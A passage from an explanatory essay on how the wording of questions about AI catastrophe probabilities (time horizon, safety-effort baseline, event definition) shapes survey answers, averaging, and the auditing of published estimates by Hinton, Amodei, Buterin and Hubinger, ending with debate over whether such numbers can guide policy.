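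When a respondent's answers fail a consistency check, the researcher should ask the respondent which number to change, not adjust one without asking. Someone who gave 8% by 2040 and 6% by 2050 may have made a typing error, or may have read the second question as covering only the decade from 2040 to 2050. If several people fail in the same way, the wording probably needs another revision. Passing is weak evidence of understanding, since a respondent who ignores the dates and writes 5% every time will pass a check that the probability doesn't fall for later dates.

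## Comparing and combining answers that rest on different readings

A respondent can pass every consistency check and still have several honest answers to a loosely worded question. A researcher therefore has to work out which answers from a survey or the news address the same question before averaging them.

### One respondent's ten answers

Ines, a hypothetical respondent, gives powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, 70% by 2070, 85% by 2100 and 95% of arriving at all. If it arrives, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 25.2% with the safety effort she expects and at 50% if nobody adds to today's effort, the figures from the earlier example of a problem that may be hard or easy. She thinks that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe and that it would follow quickly, so all her risk falls around the date of arrival. Her answer for any date is

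P(arrival by that date) × P(catastrophe | arrival)

For 2070, with the effort she expects, that is 0.70 × 25.2%, or about 18%.

| Time horizon or condition | All-things-considered | No added effort |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 10% | 20% |
| By 2070 | 18% | 35% |
| By 2100 | 21% | 42.5% |
| Ever | 24% | 47.5% |
| Given that powerful AI arrives | 25.2% | 50% |

Her highest answer is five times her lowest. Removing the 2040 deadline multiplies her estimate by about 2.4, and assuming no added effort roughly doubles it. Assuming that powerful AI arrives barely changes her estimate for "ever", because she is almost sure it will. That assumption would matter far more to someone who gave it only a 30% chance of ever arriving.

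A journalist who hears "about 20%" from Ines can't tell whether she is warning about the risk by 2040 if nobody does more to reduce it, or forecasting the risk by 2100 in the world she expects. Her numbers can also match those of someone with different beliefs. A person who thinks powerful AI is half as dangerous as Ines thinks it is, but who assumes no added effort and no deadline, would answer 0.95 × 25%, or about 24%, which is also Ines's all-things-considered answer with no deadline.

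A weakness of the table is that it uses the same arrival dates for both baselines. Licensing laws and long safety tests would probably slow AI down, so it might arrive sooner with no added effort. Suppose Ines thinks this would raise the chance of arrival by 2040 from 40% to 50% but leave the chance of eventual arrival unchanged. Her no-added-effort estimate for 2040 rises from 20% to 25%, while her estimate for "ever" stays at 47.5%. Switching to that baseline then multiplies her answer by 2.5 for 2040 and by 2 for "ever". Earlier arrival would also leave researchers less time to prepare, which could raise her 50% estimate of the risk if AI arrives. Safety research could instead speed AI up by making it easier to sell, in which case AI would arrive later with no added effort. A researcher filling in such a table for a real person should therefore ask for arrival dates under each baseline.

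### What averaging does to mixed readings

In a hypothetical survey of 100 people who all share Ines's beliefs, half read the question as all-things-considered, by 2100, and answer 21%. The other half assume no added effort and no deadline, and answer 47.5%. The mean is about 34%, which none of them would give under either reading. The results would look like two camps 26.5 points apart, although the respondents differ only in how they read the question.

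A year later, the researchers repeat the survey. Governments have passed some AI laws in the meantime, and the news has put regulation in people's minds, so 70 respondents now answer for the world they expect and 30 assume no added effort. Nobody has changed their beliefs, but the mean falls to about 29%. If *w* is the share of people who assume no added effort and no deadline, then

mean = 21.4% + 26.1% × *w*

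so each shift of 10 people moves the mean by 2.6 points. A government that had promised to act if the experts' average reached 30% would act in the first year and not in the second.

Other averages don't help. The median would be 21% in the second year, but jump to 47.5% if a majority assumed no added effort. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 33% in the first year instead of 34%. Surveying 10,000 people would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

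The researchers could convert some answers before averaging if they had asked for more than one number. Suppose the people who answered 47.5% also gave powerful AI an 85% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 95% chance of ever arriving, and said that any catastrophe would follow quickly. Dividing 47.5% by 0.95 and multiplying by 0.85 gives 42.5%, their estimate for 2100 with no added safety effort. Converting the 42.5% into the 21% would require knowing how much each person expects safety effort to help. Using a ratio from another survey would replace each respondent's opinion on this with the average opinion of other people.

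### Auditing a published figure

Most estimates in the news don't come from planned surveys, so readers have to reconstruct the question behind each one. The following steps reduce the risk of inventing parts of it.

1. Find the speaker's original words and the question that prompted them.
2. Fill in the event, the date, the baseline and the earlier events from those words.
3. Write "not stated" wherever the speaker left something out, even if the answer seems obvious.
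4. Convert the figure to another reading only if the same person has stated the numbers needed for the conversion.

Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate shows why the interviewer's question matters. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether he would put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10% (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes his reply that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", though he said nobody knew how to give a sensible one. He added that it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. Derbyshire chose the event and the ten-year limit, and neither of them mentioned a level of safety effort. Hinton was also judging a number put to him, which is a weaker claim than volunteering one. The word "could" also leaves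 some doubt about whether the 10% is the chance that AI kills everyone or the chance that it becomes able to.

Geoffrey Hinton's earlier figures leave different things unstated. In December 2024 a BBC radio interviewer asked whether his views on an AI apocalypse had changed, and he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." NDTV and the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* both gave the period as 30 years, but the quoted reply doesn't mention one. A year later he gave the same 10–20% for AI taking over the world, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*. Takeover and extinction should have the same probability only if a takeover would almost always kill everyone.

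In 2024 Hinton said he thought the existential threat was above 50%, but that his 10–20% range took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. Some lists of P(doom) figures therefore call the lower range his "all-things-considered" view. The phrase there means that he has allowed for other people's opinions, and doesn't indicate whether he has allowed for future safety effort. An auditor who took it to mean that he had would be assuming a baseline that Hinton never gave.

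If the 30 years really were his, he has changed his mind since 2024, because he now gives the same 10% risk for a third of the time. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that his timescale has shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20, and now to perhaps 10 or fewer. It is unclear from his quoted words whether he meant the time until the catastrophe or until the arrival of AI smarter than people.

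At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his P(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly", according to Axios's *Amodei on AI* (2025). The quoted answer has no time horizon or baseline and defines the outcome only loosely. The article explains P(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Axios's social media post, which Windows Central reproduced, gave the question as the probability that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the event a "society-ending disaster".

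Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". With his 25% for "really, really badly", that adds up to 100%, so either he was speaking loosely or the 25% covers every future that isn't excellent, including many in which humanity survives. He had earlier told Fortune (2023) that the risk of this going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". The later, higher figure doesn't necessarily show growing alarm, because he named no date either time and described the event differently.

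Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, provides a rare case in which one person gave two related figures. According to one viewer's account of his August 2025 appearance on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he put P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. The viewer divided the second by the first:

9% / 12% = 75%

and concluded that Buterin thinks at least three-quarters of doom would take the form of extinction before 2050. That leaves only 3 percentage points for every later extinction and every catastrophe that people survive, which the viewer considered much too little.

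The division is valid only if every extinction scenario in the 9% also counts as doom. If Buterin's 9% included 2 percentage points for, say, an engineered pandemic in which AI played no part, the share would be 7/12, or 58%. An interviewer could settle this by asking him whether the 9% covered only AI.

The viewer's next step breaks the fourth rule. To show that Buterin and Christiano disagree, the viewer cited Christiano's 2023 estimates of a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Dividing the first by the second gives 43%. The viewer then guessed that "most humans die" would mean extinction less than 70% of the time, and arrived at 30% for extinction by 2050 given doom. Christiano gave neither the 70% nor a 2050 deadline. The two men may well disagree, but the 30% is the viewer's own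 estimate, based partly on Christiano's numbers.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the next decade has the clearest event and date of the four. Maxwell reproduces the whole post, in which Hubinger adds that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes the estimate to Coxon and moves the deadline to 2030, and the page's summary adds that the risk comes from "unchecked" development. The article attributes the estimate to Hubinger and gives the right period. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubles the risk for that period.

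| Figure | Event | Time horizon | Baseline | Earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | A decade, from the interviewer's question | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Buterin, about 12% | "Doom" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Buterin, at least 9% | Human extinction, perhaps from any cause | By 2050 | Not stated | Not stated |
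| Hubinger, more than 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the four people stated a baseline. Only Hinton and Hubinger gave figures for the same event and period, and their answers aren't independent, because Derbyshire was asking Hinton about the claim Hubinger had just made. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) nevertheless lists Hubinger's figure beside Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%. A reader who averaged them, using 15% for Hinton, would get 17.5%, which isn't the probability of any specific event. The article also quotes Christiano's expectation that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence "if" they build it without more robust alignment. He attached two conditions and no number, so his statement can't be included in the average.

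### When to pool, separate or ask again

Pooling makes sense when everyone has answered the same fully specified question, or when the researcher can convert each person's answer to a common question using that person's own numbers. The remaining differences then come from beliefs and noise, as most survey readers assume.

If the researcher knows how people read the question but can't convert their answers, it is better to report the estimates for each reading separately, with the number of people who used it. For the group that shares Ines's beliefs, the first survey would report 21% from 50 people and 47.5% from another 50. The second would report 21% from 70 people and 47.5% from 30. This would show that only the number of people using each reading had changed.

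When the researcher doesn't know which reading people used, whether to ask them depends on how much their reading could affect a decision. Suppose 20 of the 100 respondents never revealed what they had assumed. If they could have used either of the group's two readings, the uncertainty about the mean is 20% of the 26-point gap, or about 5 points. That uncertainty doesn't matter to a minister who would do the same at 25% as at 30%. If the threshold for a decision falls within those 5 points, the researcher should write to the 20 people, ask what they assumed, and then ask for a fresh answer to the precise question. Some won't reply, and their answers belong in a separate row marked "reading unknown".

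Readers can rarely ask public figures to clarify a probability, but interviewers can ask, "By when, and assuming what about regulation?" Without such a follow-up, quoting the answers is more useful than averaging them. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mostly quotes the experts. One gives 50% for "an undefined time period", and two others give 70% and more than 80% without any date, so readers can see how little the three numbers have in common.

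### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates, however carefully someone words the question. They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. But there are no past AI extinctions, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution don't show whether people could control a superintelligence. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one will strike. AI risk depends on technology and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of those. The third is personal judgment, which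 they describe as a guess, and they think a government needs a better reason to restrict people's freedom.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero, a difference of at least a hundredfold. The participants were asked about the same event and date, so different readings can explain only a little of this difference. In the studies that varied the assumed safety effort, the baseline changed people's answers by a factor of about three at most.

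They argue that track records can't show whom to trust either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, the better forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

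This calculation overstates the problem. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects their scores in the same way, and they differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the test would then need roughly 100,000 forecasts under either rule, or about 1,000 if the organizers ask only about events that unlikely. A determined research group could run such a test. But the larger point still holds, because forecasters who were good at predicting rare bank failures or earthquakes might still be bad at predicting AI extinction.

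The best reply is that policymakers can't avoid judging the risk. Suppose a minister would pay $1 billion to remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk. If she rejects a licensing law purely because it costs $5 billion, she is acting as if it would remove less than half a point. Refusing to state the number makes her judgment harder to challenge without making it any better supported. A reader of the essay noticed the same problem in its conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asked how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

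Part of their answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who must justify a policy in a liberal state, but it doesn't make a low estimate more reliable than a high one. They recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. To follow this advice, a government needs to know how wide the range is. Precise wording helps, because people who all share Ines's beliefs could otherwise give answers ranging from 10% to 50%.

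Another reader argued that AI has no clean baseline, because a company that makes its product obey instructions is improving both the product and its safety. By contrast, someone estimating the risk from an asteroid can leave out human activity, and a climate scientist can describe a world in which nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk. This seems too strong, since a legislator doesn't need to know the risk with no safety work at all. She needs one estimate with a particular law and another under the rules in force on a particular date, and respondents can imagine both situations.

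No wording of a question can supply missing evidence. If an optimist's theory and a pessimist's theory have both correctly predicted everything AI has done so far, the record gives no reason to favor either, and two people who started out far apart should stay far apart. The adversarial collaboration in 2023 gave both sides the same question and eight weeks to discuss it, and they finished at 0.12% and 20%. A minister who reads those two numbers learns that well-informed people disagree enormously about the same event, but not who is right. Kapoor and Narayanan have good reason to ask forecasters to publish their reasoning with their numbers, and to warn against presenting a survey average as if it were a measurement.

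### Whether to stop using P(doom)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no doubt that AI is dangerous, objects to trading P(doom) figures because he thinks it distracts people from asking what would prevent the disaster. He also distrusts turning intuitions into numbers. In 2008 he advised against using non-numerical procedures to produce what look like numerical probabilities, and he has since written that forcing one's intuitions into that form may do violence to one's mind.

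A commenter who shares this distrust compared a probability to an average. If two people at a party each have two numbers and tell each other that their average is seven, they will probably think they agree, although one may have 7 and 7 and the other 1 and 13. Before they spoke, they at least knew they had no information about each other's numbers. The same commenter keeps probabilities out of blog posts because about half the discussion would be about the number.

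Much of this applies to a bare P(doom) but not to a set of estimates for different policies. Two people could both put the risk at 60%. One thinks it is 95% unless governments halt the development of superintelligence and 3% if they do, and gives a halt a 38% chance. The other thinks it is 60% either way. Only the first has a reason to campaign for a halt, and asking each of them for two conditional estimates would reveal this. Yudkowsky's own phrase, "action-conditional doom", describes the same kind of question.

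He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction, but that question also involves probabilities. One reader compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Any honest answer would have been a policy that made an invasion less likely, and the next question would have been how much less likely. Another researcher, who works on preventing AI takeover, reported constantly using conditional probabilities, such as the risk if a responsible company has a three-year lead, to decide which scenarios to work on.

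Numbers can also start the kind of discussion Yudkowsky wants. The viewer who compared Buterin's 12% and 9% went on to point out that powerful AI might not arrive until 2045, so extinction could come after 2050, and that Christiano gave substantial weight to takeovers in which fewer than half of humans die. The viewer might not have raised these points about how events would unfold if Buterin had called doom "unlikely" and extinction by 2050 "also unlikely".

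Careful wording does not stop people from using their probability to signal where they stand. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a high P(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause. They also recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because hers was only 15%, which they consider about a thousand times too high for that label. She could still have called it optimistic if the question had specified the event, the date and the baseline.

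A precise question can also make a vague belief look precise. Ines can give 42.5% for one reading and 47.5% for another because her beliefs are invented. If Christiano were asked the same two questions, his answers might vary more from one day to the next than they would between the "by 2100" and "ever" readings.
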